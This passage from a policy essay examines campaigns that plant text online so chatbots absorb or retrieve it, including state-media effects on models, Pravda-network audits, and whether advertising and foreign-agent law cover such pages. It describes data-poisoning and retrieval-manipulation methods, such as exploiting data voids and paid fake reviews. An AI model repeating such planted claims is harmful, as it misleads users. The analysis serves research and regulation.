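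Other Chinese text also made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more. In normal pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others.

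### Does it reach users?

None of these experiments traces a campaign's text into a commercial chatbot. The best evidence that published text reaches users through training comes from asking commercial models the same question in two languages. A model answering in Chinese draws more on Chinese training text, so state media should influence those answers more than answers in English. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without telling them which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, their judgments split about evenly.

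The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more prompting in its own language tended to produce answers that favoured its government. Good Authority shows the same pattern in a repeat of the test with GPT-5.5. This is a correlation, and people in unfree countries may write favourably about their governments out of fear or conviction as well as by copying state media. But together with the training experiment, it is good evidence that a national media system can shape what models say. These findings don't show whether a campaign the size of the Hanover Institute's, with 124 reports, can do the same.

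Most other audits of chatbots concern retrieval, and their results differ widely. In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, according to The Decoder. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of their answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids*, 2025). The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, tested two newer models and found that both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

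The choice of questions explains much of this gap. Three of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues used were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, so a chatbot searching the web would find the debunking. GDI took all of its questions from "data voids", subjects with little or no reliable coverage. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. It had not, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report, and the claim appeared only on Russian state-aligned sites.

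The audits also counted different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned the user about it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These are the figures to compare with the 5%, and they are still much higher, as one would expect from harder questions. Answers to the same question can also vary. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the model's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating it as fact.

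NewsGuard's one-third figure is harder to interpret. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did count debunkings separately, so the last objection presumably concerns borderline answers. Obscure questions are a reasonable way to find out where chatbots fail, but they can't show how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

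The wording of a question, as well as its subject, affects which sources chatbots cite. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited a source that the institute attributes to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a fixed view. Only two links led to the Pravda network, which suggests that the chatbots drew more on openly state-run outlets and other Russian-linked sites.

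The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a higher figure in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). Its researcher Leah Siskind said that 52% of chatbot answers about three international conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda, though citing a source is not the same as agreeing with it. She blames news publishers' decisions to block AI crawlers and put articles behind paywalls. A search engine can rank a newspaper article highly without reading all of it, but a chatbot needs the text to summarise it, and state media are free. Li, Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern in training data, where independent outlets disappeared and controlled ones stayed.

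Audits like these can't separate the effect of a retrieved page from everything else that shapes an answer. To isolate that effect, Li, Haider and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varied what the models could retrieve. Giving a model one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and so meant for foreigners. Retrieving state media made answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and more in only 2. When a model could retrieve state media from all the countries in a dispute, its answers became more consistent across languages but even less likely to match Wikipedia. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

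Alyukov and colleagues propose data voids as an alternative to the theory that Russia has deliberately "groomed" chatbots. In their test, all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites responded to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories or came from NewsGuard's list. If grooming worked, they argue, such citations would appear across all kinds of questions. That doesn't follow, because a publisher whose grooming succeeded only where it had no competition would produce the same pattern. A data void explains why a chatbot finds a page, while grooming concerns why someone wrote it, so both can apply to the same page. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void artificially. At the FDD event, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought that both were at work.

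The evidence from chatbot tests counts mainly against the idea that sheer volume is enough to change what models say. The Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year, yet the tested chatbots hardly ever used them on well-covered subjects. The network has more opportunity on subjects that other outlets ignore, where a few pages may be enough to influence a chatbot's answers.

This problem may also be hard to solve by blocking known propaganda sites. When GDI excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, the number of answers whose searches turned up these sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the exclusion made no clear difference to how many answers agreed with the false or contested claim (10 against 13 of 34). The test is too small to settle the matter, but blocking a site does not create the missing reliable coverage.

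## Does advertising and endorsement law already cover it?

Companies that pay for praise already have to disclose the payment under US, EU and UK law. But regulators developed these rules for people who see the praise, and text aimed at AI training mostly affects people who never see it. In a hypothetical case, a mattress company pays a marketing agency to place 500 reviews on small websites. Each review recommends the company's mattress under the name of an apparently independent tester and leaves out the payment. Few people visit the sites, but a crawler copies them and a developer trains a model on the copies. The model later recommends the mattress to a user who asks which one to buy.

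The law clearly covers the reviews as web pages, but it is uncertain whether the law protects the chatbot's user. A label on the pages would probably not help that user much.

### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, using a test for deception that the FTC (1983) set out in a letter to a congressional committee. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) applies the same test to native advertising.

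The test has three parts. There must be a representation, omission or practice. It must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product or advertisement.

The mattress reviews meet the first part because they present a paid message as a tester's own opinion. For the second part, the FTC considers an advertisement's "net impression", the overall message that its words, images and layout convey together. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. A tester's name and a magazine-style layout would lead many readers to assume the review is independent. The FTC presumes that passing off an advertisement as an independent review is material, because people are more likely to believe a review.

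A misleading format is deceptive even when every claim about the product is true, so the company couldn't defend the reviews by showing that its mattress is excellent. Pointing out how few people visited the sites wouldn't help much either, because the test is whether the reviews are likely to mislead the people who read them, and there is no minimum audience. The FTC might well decide, though, that such a small case isn't worth its time.

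The FTC has applied this reasoning to print for more than half a century. In 1968 it considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants by describing how the chef prepared a meal, whether there was dancing and what dinner cost. The FTC concluded that the column looked like an impartial feature even with exact prices, and suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to it. A year earlier, it had warned that some advertisements copy a news article so exactly that even this caption would be "meaningless and incapable of curing the deception".

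In 2011 the FTC brought a series of cases over fake news sites that promoted weight-loss pills and other products. The sites had names like those of local television stations, logos of real news companies, bylines and reader comments, and each featured a supposed journalist who had tested the product. Some carried the word "Advertorial" in small print in the top border, but the FTC alleged that they were still deceptive. Those defendants settled, but a federal court had already held in a 2003 case about paid articles promoting shares that an "advertorial" label did not tell readers that the companies had bought the articles.

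In a 2015 case closer to the mattress reviews, the FTC alleged that sellers of children's dietary supplements had presented their own website as an independent scientific resource and concealed their connection to it. The "third-party properties" Piro offers to build for its clients could raise the same problem if readers take them for independent sites.

### Which paid reviews need a label?

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how Section 5 applies to praise that seems to come from someone other than the advertiser. They are the agency's interpretation of the law, so the FTC must still show in each case that a company violated Section 5 itself.

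The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion, belief, finding or experience of someone other than the sponsor. The endorser can be a person, group or institution and need only appear to exist, so invented testers count, as would an invented mattress institute.

A material connection between endorser and seller requires disclosure if the audience would not reasonably expect it, which again means that a significant minority doesn't understand or expect it. Payment, free products, family ties, early access and the chance to win a prize can all count. A film star who praises a food's taste in a television commercial doesn't need to disclose being paid, because viewers expect it. A paid tester on what looks like an independent review site does, because readers would not expect the payment.

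The disclosure has to make the nature of the connection clear without giving every detail, so "The manufacturer paid for this review" would probably be enough. The company would not have to say how much it paid or that it hoped to influence chatbots, because the Guides cover connections rather than purposes. A compliant label could therefore leave out the fact that distinguishes text aimed at AI training from other advertising.

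A disclosure's placement matters more than its length. It must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it should also be unavoidable. The FTC's examples of inadequate disclosures include one on an influencer's profile page, one behind a link marked "more", and one in a talk show's closing credits. Clock Tower X's statements at the foot of its pages would probably also be inadequate if the firm were selling a consumer product.

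Several parties can be liable at once. The mattress company is responsible for unsupported claims and undisclosed connections, and the FTC expects it to instruct its endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. The testers can be liable if they fail to disclose the payment. Advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers and reputation management companies can also be liable if they create or spread endorsements they know or should know are deceptive. Generative engine optimisation agencies clearly belong in this group. The developer that trains on the reviews does not, because it didn't write them or take money to spread them.

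The FTC has become more lenient towards companies that only supply writing software. In December 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI tool could generate unlimited reviews, and banned it from offering such a service. The FTC set that order aside a year later, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued that the possibility of misuse does not make a tool illegal. A firm that orders 500 specific reviews for a client would find it hard to use that argument.

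### When a label is not enough

Some paid reviews are deceptive even when the payment is disclosed. The FTC gives the example of a manufacturer that offers customers $20 each to write positive reviews on other companies' websites. These reviews are deceptive because customers must praise the product to be paid. If they were free to criticise it without consequences, a clear disclosure would be appropriate.

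Another example is a headphone review site that ranks products higher if their makers pay. Disclosing that the site receives payments would not be enough, because the payments determine the ranking. In a third example, a trampoline company runs a review site in the name of an independent trampoline institute, which is deceptive because the institute is not independent.

A prominent label would make the mattress company's reviews lawful if it paid real testers for honest verdicts, but not if it paid for recommendations or invented the testers. It could still publish the same sales points openly as its own advertisement, because readers would then know whose opinion they were getting. This limits the comparison with sponsored content, which a label normally makes acceptable, because much of the worst text aimed at AI training would be unlawful even with a label.

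The Guides carry no fines of their own, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. A separate FTC rule on fake reviews, finalised in 2024, fills part of this gap. It bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, paying for customer reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and company-controlled sites that pose as independent review sites. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, so the theoretical maximum would exceed $25 million if all 500 mattress reviews broke the rule. But the rule doesn't generally require labels on paid reviews, so testers who gave honest opinions for money would come under Section 5 and the Guides.

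Few companies are likely to face the maximum penalty. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Customer Experience Dive that by some estimates, between 8% and 40% of the reviews people encounter are fake. Mondaq reported that the FTC sent warning letters under the rule to ten companies in December 2025.

### Does the law protect the chatbot's user?

In all of this, the deceived consumer is a visitor to a review site. If the site has few visitors, any harm falls mainly on chatbot users, and there are two ways to read Section 5 as it applies to them.

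On the narrow reading, only consumers who see the reviews themselves count, and a model is not a consumer. The chatbot's user receives a different message, generated by the software of another company that took no money from the mattress maker. The FTC judges an advertisement by how reasonable consumers would interpret it, and the user never sees the advertisement.

Materiality would also be hard to prove. At 800 words each, the 500 reviews together would contain about as much text as the smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model, and most of that dose's effect was gone after post-training.

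If this reading is right, a prominent label on each page satisfies the law, although the chatbot's user learns nothing from it. Pages that only crawlers can see might not need a label at all, because they have no human readers to mislead. A company could then avoid disclosure by hiding its paid reviews from people, contrary to the law's purpose.

On the wide reading, the whole campaign is the deceptive practice. The company paid for the reviews so that chatbots would repeat the praise to shoppers, who are its real audience. The FTC judges advertising aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of that group. It also presumes that consumers' interpretation of a message is reasonable if it is the one the advertiser intended, and the company intended shoppers to hear a neutral recommendation.

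Some of the examples in the Guides support the wide reading, although they involve older technology. They show that a disclosure has to remain clear when people see the message on another device or in a repost. In one, an advertisement's disclosure is clear on a computer but not on a smartphone, and the FTC considers it inadequate because some consumers will see the advertisement on their phones. In another, a clinic reposts a paid athlete's endorsement without the original disclosure, so the clinic has to disclose the connection again.

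The closest example concerns star ratings. A company gives customers a free product and $30 to review it on the company's website, leaves them free to criticise it, and ensures that every review discloses the incentive. The practice could still be deceptive if the paid reviews materially raise the product's average rating, because some shoppers look only at the average. The company would probably have to disclose the incentive to those shoppers too. A model's recommendation is somewhat like that average because it draws on many reviews and leaves out their disclosures.

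The company in the star-rating example, however, controls the website and can put a notice beside the average, while the mattress company cannot put one in a chatbot's answer. On the wide reading, a label on the page is not enough, so the mattress company would have to stop paying for reviews that models learn from, or keep them out of crawls, unless the law moved the duty to disclose to the chatbot's developer. A court might hesitate to read that much into a statute that never mentions AI.

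The narrow reading is the safer prediction for training. In all the FTC's examples, someone sees the advertisement itself or a rating built directly from reviews, and it is much harder to show that a training corpus led to a particular sentence in an answer. The wide reading is stronger for retrieval, where a chatbot may paraphrase a particular review seconds after fetching it. A label that the user sees only after following the link to the review might come too late, because the FTC holds that in native advertising, a disclosure on the page behind a link does not cure a misleading impression created by the link itself.

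FTC staff take a similar approach to sharing in their guide to native advertising for businesses. When a paid article has social media sharing buttons, the advertiser should ensure that the resulting link doesn't look like a link to an ordinary article. But an advertiser designs its own sharing buttons, not the chatbot.

The FTC doesn't need to choose between these readings as long as the mattress reviews are unlabelled and open to the public. It could act on behalf of the few human visitors, and an order against the reviews would incidentally protect future chatbot users, though it wouldn't change models already trained on the reviews. The choice matters once a company labels its pages properly or hides them from people.

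### What regulators have said

The FTC does not appear to have made any statement on generative engine optimisation. The closest is a proposed policy statement about AI developers, on which it invited comments until 31 July. In it, the FTC (2026) argues that a developer may deceive consumers by distorting its system's output to serve undisclosed ideological objectives.

Under the FTC's proposal, as McDonald Hopkins' *The FTC wants your AI to tell the truth* summarises it, developers implicitly promise users the most accurate output they can achieve. People reportedly accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, so the FTC believes they reasonably expect that nobody has secretly skewed the answers. Such users would presumably object to a mattress company's influence as well as to an ideological one. But the proposal concerns developers who deliberately steer their systems,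 not those who unknowingly train on paid reviews.

The assumption is open to dispute. Sayyed (2026) objects in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, that the FTC has to find that a company made a representation and can't assume it. If an implied claim isn't evident from the company's own words, the agency needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers would infer it. The same objection would apply to the wide reading in the mattress case. Someone would have to show what people believe a chatbot's recommendation is based on, and a user who assumes it reflects whatever is on the web may not expect it to be very independent.

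China has dealt with the practice more directly. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights programme exposed firms that flood the internet with fabricated reviews and endorsements to influence chatbots. Some also offered to smear a client's competitors by feeding AI systems false information about them, according to CGTN (2026). In January, the State Administration for Market Regulation had called AI-generated advertising a major challenge. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, written by advertising lawyers, treats the broadcast as a policy signal, though China Daily noted that the country had no specific regulations on these firms' services.

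By October the trade had voluntary standards, which cover visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026). That month Shenzhen's market regulator announced a fine of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for a small optimisation firm that had mass-produced false rankings, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026). The fine was modest, but the case shows that a regulator can penalise such text under ordinary rules on false promotion.

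Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that existing Chinese law covers the clearest cases. A company that invents rankings or scores can break the law on false promotion even if nobody proves that an AI cited them or that a consumer believed them. What the AI did with the text may affect the size of the penalty. This approach avoids the hardest problem with the wide American reading, because the authorities can judge the company by what it published.

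Chen and Zhu find it harder to classify text that is true sentence by sentence but selective and heavily repeated, as much of the Hanover Institute's output is. They do not think frequent publication is unlawful in itself. A regulator should ask whether the text is true and fairly distributed, whether readers can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms fair competition. Because a single chatbot answer proves little, Chen and Zhu would want repeated tests over time and records of what the company published where before linking such a campaign to a chatbot's behaviour.

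Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging the practice by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality, and counts China's existing duty to identify advertisements among the rules that apply. However, an advertising label that helps a visitor to the page may never reach a chatbot's user.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

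The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 combines a general test with a list of practices that are always unfair. Item 11 covers editorial content in the media that promotes a product without making clear that a company paid for the promotion. The mattress reviews would fit if small review sites count as media. A regulator would not have to show that the missing notice changed anyone's decision, so in this respect the item is stricter than the American test.

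Item 11a, added later, requires whoever provides search results to disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking, much as the FTC advises search engines to do. It fits the mattress case less well because the company paid an agency to write reviews and gave the chatbot's operator nothing. An answer that comes from the model's training is also hard to describe as a search result, although a chatbot that retrieves and ranks products might count as providing search results.

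The directive's general test may protect the chatbot's user better. It covers practices that distort the decisions of the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed", as quoted in *The Use Of Generative Ai In Advertising* (Barata Mir, 2026). The company did not address its reviews to anyone in particular, but they arguably reach the user through the model. The company would reply that only the chatbot's own words reached the user. The directive also covers factually correct information if its overall presentation is likely to deceive, so the reviews could breach it even if they are true.

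A second EU directive, on misleading advertising, also protects competitors. A rival manufacturer that loses sales to a deceptive campaign may have more reason than any single shopper to investigate why chatbots keep recommending one mattress. Its definition of misleading advertising again depends on the people the advertising addresses or reaches, so the rival would face the same argument about the chatbot's user.

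The UK has the most detailed rules on reviews. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes both as automatically unfair in *Online reviews and endorsements information for businesses*. The mattress company would break the ban by concealing its payments, even if the testers gave their honest opinions. Its agency would also be at risk. The CMA's *Reviews*, a guide for businesses and agencies, warns search optimisation companies that they and their clients may both break the law by arranging fake reviews.

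The CMA's *Fake reviews guidance* could even cover the chatbot's answer. It counts a written blog as a possible form of review, and the ban extends to information "derived from or influenced by" reviews. An average star rating is clearly such information, and a recommendation that a model bases on mattress reviews arguably is too, whether the reviews reached it through training or retrieval. If a court agreed, the chatbot's operator might have duties as the publisher of that information. The guidance does not settle this, and the argument would be easier to make for an answer that summarises retrieved reviews than for one that reflects thousands of pages of training data.

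The CMA can fine companies directly, up to 10% of annual turnover, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on reviews and social media endorsements*. For a large manufacturer, that could be far more than the American maximum for 500 reviews. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the CMA examined more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes. The CMA then opened five investigations into fake and misleading reviews.

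### Only commercial speech

These rules apply only when someone is promoting something commercial. The FTC limits its native advertising statement to commercial speech it has authority to regulate, and decides what qualifies using factors from a 1988 case involving the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The EU directive likewise concerns commercial practices. Barata Mir explains that the European Court of Human Rights allows more restrictions on commercial speech than on editorial speech, which gives lawmakers more freedom to require labels on advertisements than on essays.

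The commercial category is fairly wide. In the Guides, a "product" can be a service, a brand, a company or an entire industry. Claims about a type of product, or against a competitor's product, can also count as advertising. An AI company that paid for 500 supposedly independent articles praising the safety of its models could therefore face the same questions as the mattress company.

However, a text is not an advertisement just because a business paid for it. In an example from FTC staff, a running-shoe company pays a fitness magazine for an article about beautiful places to visit. The article does not promote the company's products, so it needs no advertising label. By the same reasoning, the mattress company could pay for 500 unlabelled articles on why people need eight hours' sleep, and models could learn from them.

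Silverbook's novels are even further from advertising, since they offer nothing for sale. A client pays for the Hanover Institute's reports, but they promote a government's position, so any duty to label them has to come from other law.

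## What do the rules for political and foreign-government messages add?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 made the Clock Tower X contract public. Unlike advertising law, it doesn't require proof that a message misled anyone, so it matters less that a chatbot's user never sees the original page. But it applies only to people in the United States who work for foreign clients. EU rules on political advertising also cover some domestic sponsors. A general duty to label text aimed at AI training would go further than either, and American courts would probably strike it down.

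### Who has to register, and what they must disclose

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) defines an agent as someone who acts at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a "foreign principal" and carries out certain activities in the United States. These activities include lobbying, public relations, publicity and "political activities". The statute, reproduced in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, counts foreign governments, political parties, companies and most individuals abroad as foreign principals.

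These definitions suit text aimed at AI well. An activity is political if the person doing it believes or intends that it will "in any way influence" officials or a section of the American public on US policy or a foreign government's interests. The definition does not require the public to see the original text. A publicity agent is anyone who directly or indirectly publishes written matter "of any kind". A firm that writes pages for a foreign ministry so that chatbots will repeat them to Americans seems to fit both definitions. Clock Tower X and Piro both registered, so a court had no reason to decide the question for either firm.

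Agents must register within ten days of agreeing to the work, and before they start it. They must submit a sworn statement that includes their contracts, how they will carry them out, and recent payments and spending. Piro's description of its work, which left out AI, seems incomplete under that requirement if the firm was writing for chatbots. Agents must also keep their correspondence with the client and let officials inspect it, according to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Those records could show whether the writer meant to influence a model, which readers can't tell from the page itself.

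The U.S. Code's *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023), section 614, sets the rules for the material itself. Agents must place a "conspicuous statement" in the material and file copies within 48 hours of starting to distribute it. The filing duty covers printed matter and anything suited to, or meant for, circulation among two or more people, but the labelling duty has no such minimum. An agent who privately handed a set of documents to one AI developer might therefore not have to file them but would still have to label them.

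The standard statement names the agent and the foreign principal, and refers readers to the Justice Department for more information. It doesn't mention the payment or the purpose. For films and broadcasts, the statement must come at the beginning, but the department's guidance doesn't specify where it must appear on a web page. It can therefore go at the foot of the page, where text extraction tends to discard it. The Attorney General can define "conspicuous" by rule, and so could require the statement in a page's opening lines without waiting for Congress.

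FARA exempts diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, and religious, academic, artistic or scientific work that isn't political. It also exempts private, nonpolitical trade, so an American agency could write 500 reviews for a foreign mattress company without registering. A news organisation is not an agent if Americans own at least 80% of it and no foreign principal finances or directs it. A site funded by a foreign government to imitate a local newspaper would fail that test.

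### What registration achieved and what it missed

In the case of Israel's campaign, the law has worked mainly through journalists who read the filings. Shaw (2025), in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, used filings from late September 2025 to identify three newly registered firms with contracts worth at least $10 million. Poulson used Clock Tower X's filings to connect the firm's separately named brands to one client. Chatbot users who never search the register may still hear about a campaign from someone who has. The register's data is also available in machine-readable formats, so an AI developer could search it for the sponsors of websites in a training corpus.

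Publicity can also make firms give up the work. The public relations firm SKDK had a $600,000 contract with Israel's foreign ministry and, according to Shaw, planned to flood social media with automated posts. It ended the contract within days after Sludge reported the plans, though it denied having carried them out. Israel hired other firms, so the effect on the whole campaign may have been small.

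These rules depend on firms registering, and for much of FARA's history the government did little about those that didn't. FARA.us, a reference site on the law, reports two criminal cases between 1967 and 1987 and ten between 1988 and 2018. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the department's enforcement of the law. Prosecutions then became more common, though most concerned secret lobbying rather than publications.

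Two of the exceptions resemble cases that could arise with text aimed at AI. Pierre Girgis, whom prosecutors had accused of acting as an unregistered Egyptian agent, pleaded guilty in 2024 to distributing material without the conspicuous statement. That offence carries at most six months in prison, compared with five years for a wilful failure to register. In the same year Barry Bennett, whose firm had registered as an agent for Qatar, agreed to pay $100,000 over a second, unregistered company called Yemen Watch, which had run a $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia that included opinion articles and a documentary series. The Justice Department's *Recent Cases* describes Bennett as operating the company covertly, with separate funding from the foreign government. A firm that has registered for one campaign may therefore not have disclosed its others.

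It is harder to say how the department would treat an unlabelled website now. In February 2025 the Attorney General limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling espionage, which probably excludes an American agency writing web pages, though the department could still ask a court to order the agency to comply. In May 2026, however, a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register for work under a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, see an increasingly aggressive approach, but prosecutors have also halted a foreign-agent case against a former CIA analyst (Law360, *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*).

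Strict enforcement of Section 614 would still miss a lot of text. The section applies only to agents "within the United States", so it doesn't reach the operator of the Pravda network in Crimea. It also doesn't cover American sponsors, whether companies, campaign groups, rich individuals or the government itself.

### The Pentagon-linked news sites

*Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) traces the US government's disclosures through three generations of foreign-language news sites. The first sites, which began around 2008, openly acknowledged military sponsorship. Their successors still named US Central Command, usually on an "About" page. Two newer sites, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, call themselves the product of "an international media organization" funded from the US government budget. A reader would learn which government pays for the sites, but not that the military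 may be involved.

DiResta connected seven current or recent sites through shared code and advertising accounts. General Dynamics Information Technology, the original military contractor, was running Google adverts for all of them. She cautions that this does not prove who commissions or controls the articles.

Entorno Diario, the one aimed at Latin America, shows why a sponsor's name would matter even if the facts were right. About 70% of its 553 recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to portray Chinese involvement in the region favourably. A check of 42 articles found only one major factual error. Like the Hanover Institute's reports, the articles persuaded mostly through the choice of what to include.

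Readers on X asked its chatbot Grok about Entorno Diario's posts about 31 times. In the replies DiResta reviewed from across the network, Grok assessed individual claims but never identified the sites as American government outlets. The sites paid for adverts to attract human readers, and there is no evidence that anyone wrote them to influence models. Still, the disclosure on the website did not help people who saw an article in a social media post and asked a chatbot about it.

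Congress could close this gap with little legal difficulty by ordering the Pentagon and its contractors to name the responsible agency on every article they publish for it. The constitutional right to free speech protects people from the government, so a government department cannot invoke it against Congress.

### Can such a law be turned on critics?

Someone can be a foreign agent under FARA even if they are unpaid or work for an American organisation that a foreign principal funds, as King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century* explains. If a British charity asks an American blogger to write an essay in favour of stricter US laws on AI, partly for future models to learn from, a literal reading of FARA may require the blogger to register. FARA exempts activities that don't mainly serve a foreign interest, but the blogger would have to prove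 that the exemption applied.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) accepts that governments should restrict foreign interference but considers FARA too broad. ICNL writes in *Foreign Agents Registration Act* that officials have repeatedly "weaponized" the law against nonprofits and activists. ICNL (2025) argued in a comment on proposed FARA regulations that the law also confuses nonprofits and infringes free speech.

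A Justice Department notice of 16 September 2026 has become an example of this danger, though a weaker one than some reports suggest. In it, the department reminded the public that anyone who acts publicly as an agent of a foreign power, including by holding demonstrations that further its propaganda, must register or face up to five years in prison. Two days earlier, President Trump had written of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, concluded that the notice targeted opponents of AI.

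The timing is suggestive, but the notice mentions neither AI nor data centres and affirms the right to express opinions, as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026). Klippenstein's paraphrase also omits the condition that the person must be acting as an agent. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) instead treats the notice as an attack on protest against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, reads it as a general reminder that might precede more enforcement.

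A June letter from Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, is better evidence of pressure on AI's critics. Cotton asked the department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to data centres and, according to Klippenstein, complained that no group in the alleged network had faced FARA charges. Later that month Crozier (2026), in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, cited a source who said that a grand jury was investigating a former technology executive who funds left-wing activism. A Gallup survey found that 71% of Americans oppose a data centre in their area, so most opponents presumably need no foreign encouragement, though a foreign campaign may well exist.

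Prosecutors have won a case against activists under a related law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, which covers agents of foreign governments and has no public register. In 2024, a jury acquitted leaders of the African People's Socialist Party and their associates of acting as unregistered Russian agents but convicted them of conspiring to do so. An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2026, according to The Militant's *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026). The newspaper attributes the case to FARA, which is a common mistake, according to FARA.us.

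A duty to label text aimed at AI training would give officials similar discretion over whom to pursue. They could use it against critics of AI, some of whom write with future models in mind.

### Does a page written for a model count as a political advert in the EU?

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers political advertising by both foreign and domestic sponsors. It defines political advertising as preparing, publishing or disseminating a message "by any means", normally for payment, through in-house work or as part of a campaign. The message must also meet one of two conditions.

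A message can count as political in two ways. The first is that it comes from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a minister in an EU country, and isn't purely private or commercial. This condition doesn't depend on the message's effect, so if a party paid for 500 pages praising its tax plan, the pages would probably need labels even if only crawlers visited them. The second covers any sponsor, but the message has to be both liable and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations.

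A sponsor who wants chatbots to repeat its claims to voters clearly meets the "designed" part. "Liable" is harder to show, because it requires a clear and substantial link between the message and its potential influence. A regulator could more easily show this link for a page that chatbots retrieve in the week before a vote than for one that might enter a training corpus. Because software doesn't vote, the sponsor would have no reason to pay for the page unless people eventually received the message, which weakens any argument that the page's audience is software.

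Many foreign-government texts would still fall outside the regulation. Its list of political actors doesn't include governments outside the EU, so a report like the Hanover Institute's on the Rothschilds would be covered only if its sponsor was trying to affect a European vote or law. The regulation also excludes unpaid opinions expressed in a personal capacity, such as an essayist's views on AI policy.

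Where the regulation applies, the label must identify the message as a political advert, name the sponsor and lead to a notice with details such as the amount paid. FARA's statement discloses less. Publishers must also keep the label in place when others share the advert, but they cannot do this once a developer trains a model on it. The duties are heavy enough that Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU.

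### What the US Constitution allows

American courts treat an order to say something as a restriction on speech, much like an order to stay silent. The First Amendment therefore applies to required labels, and the government needs a stronger justification for some labels than for others.

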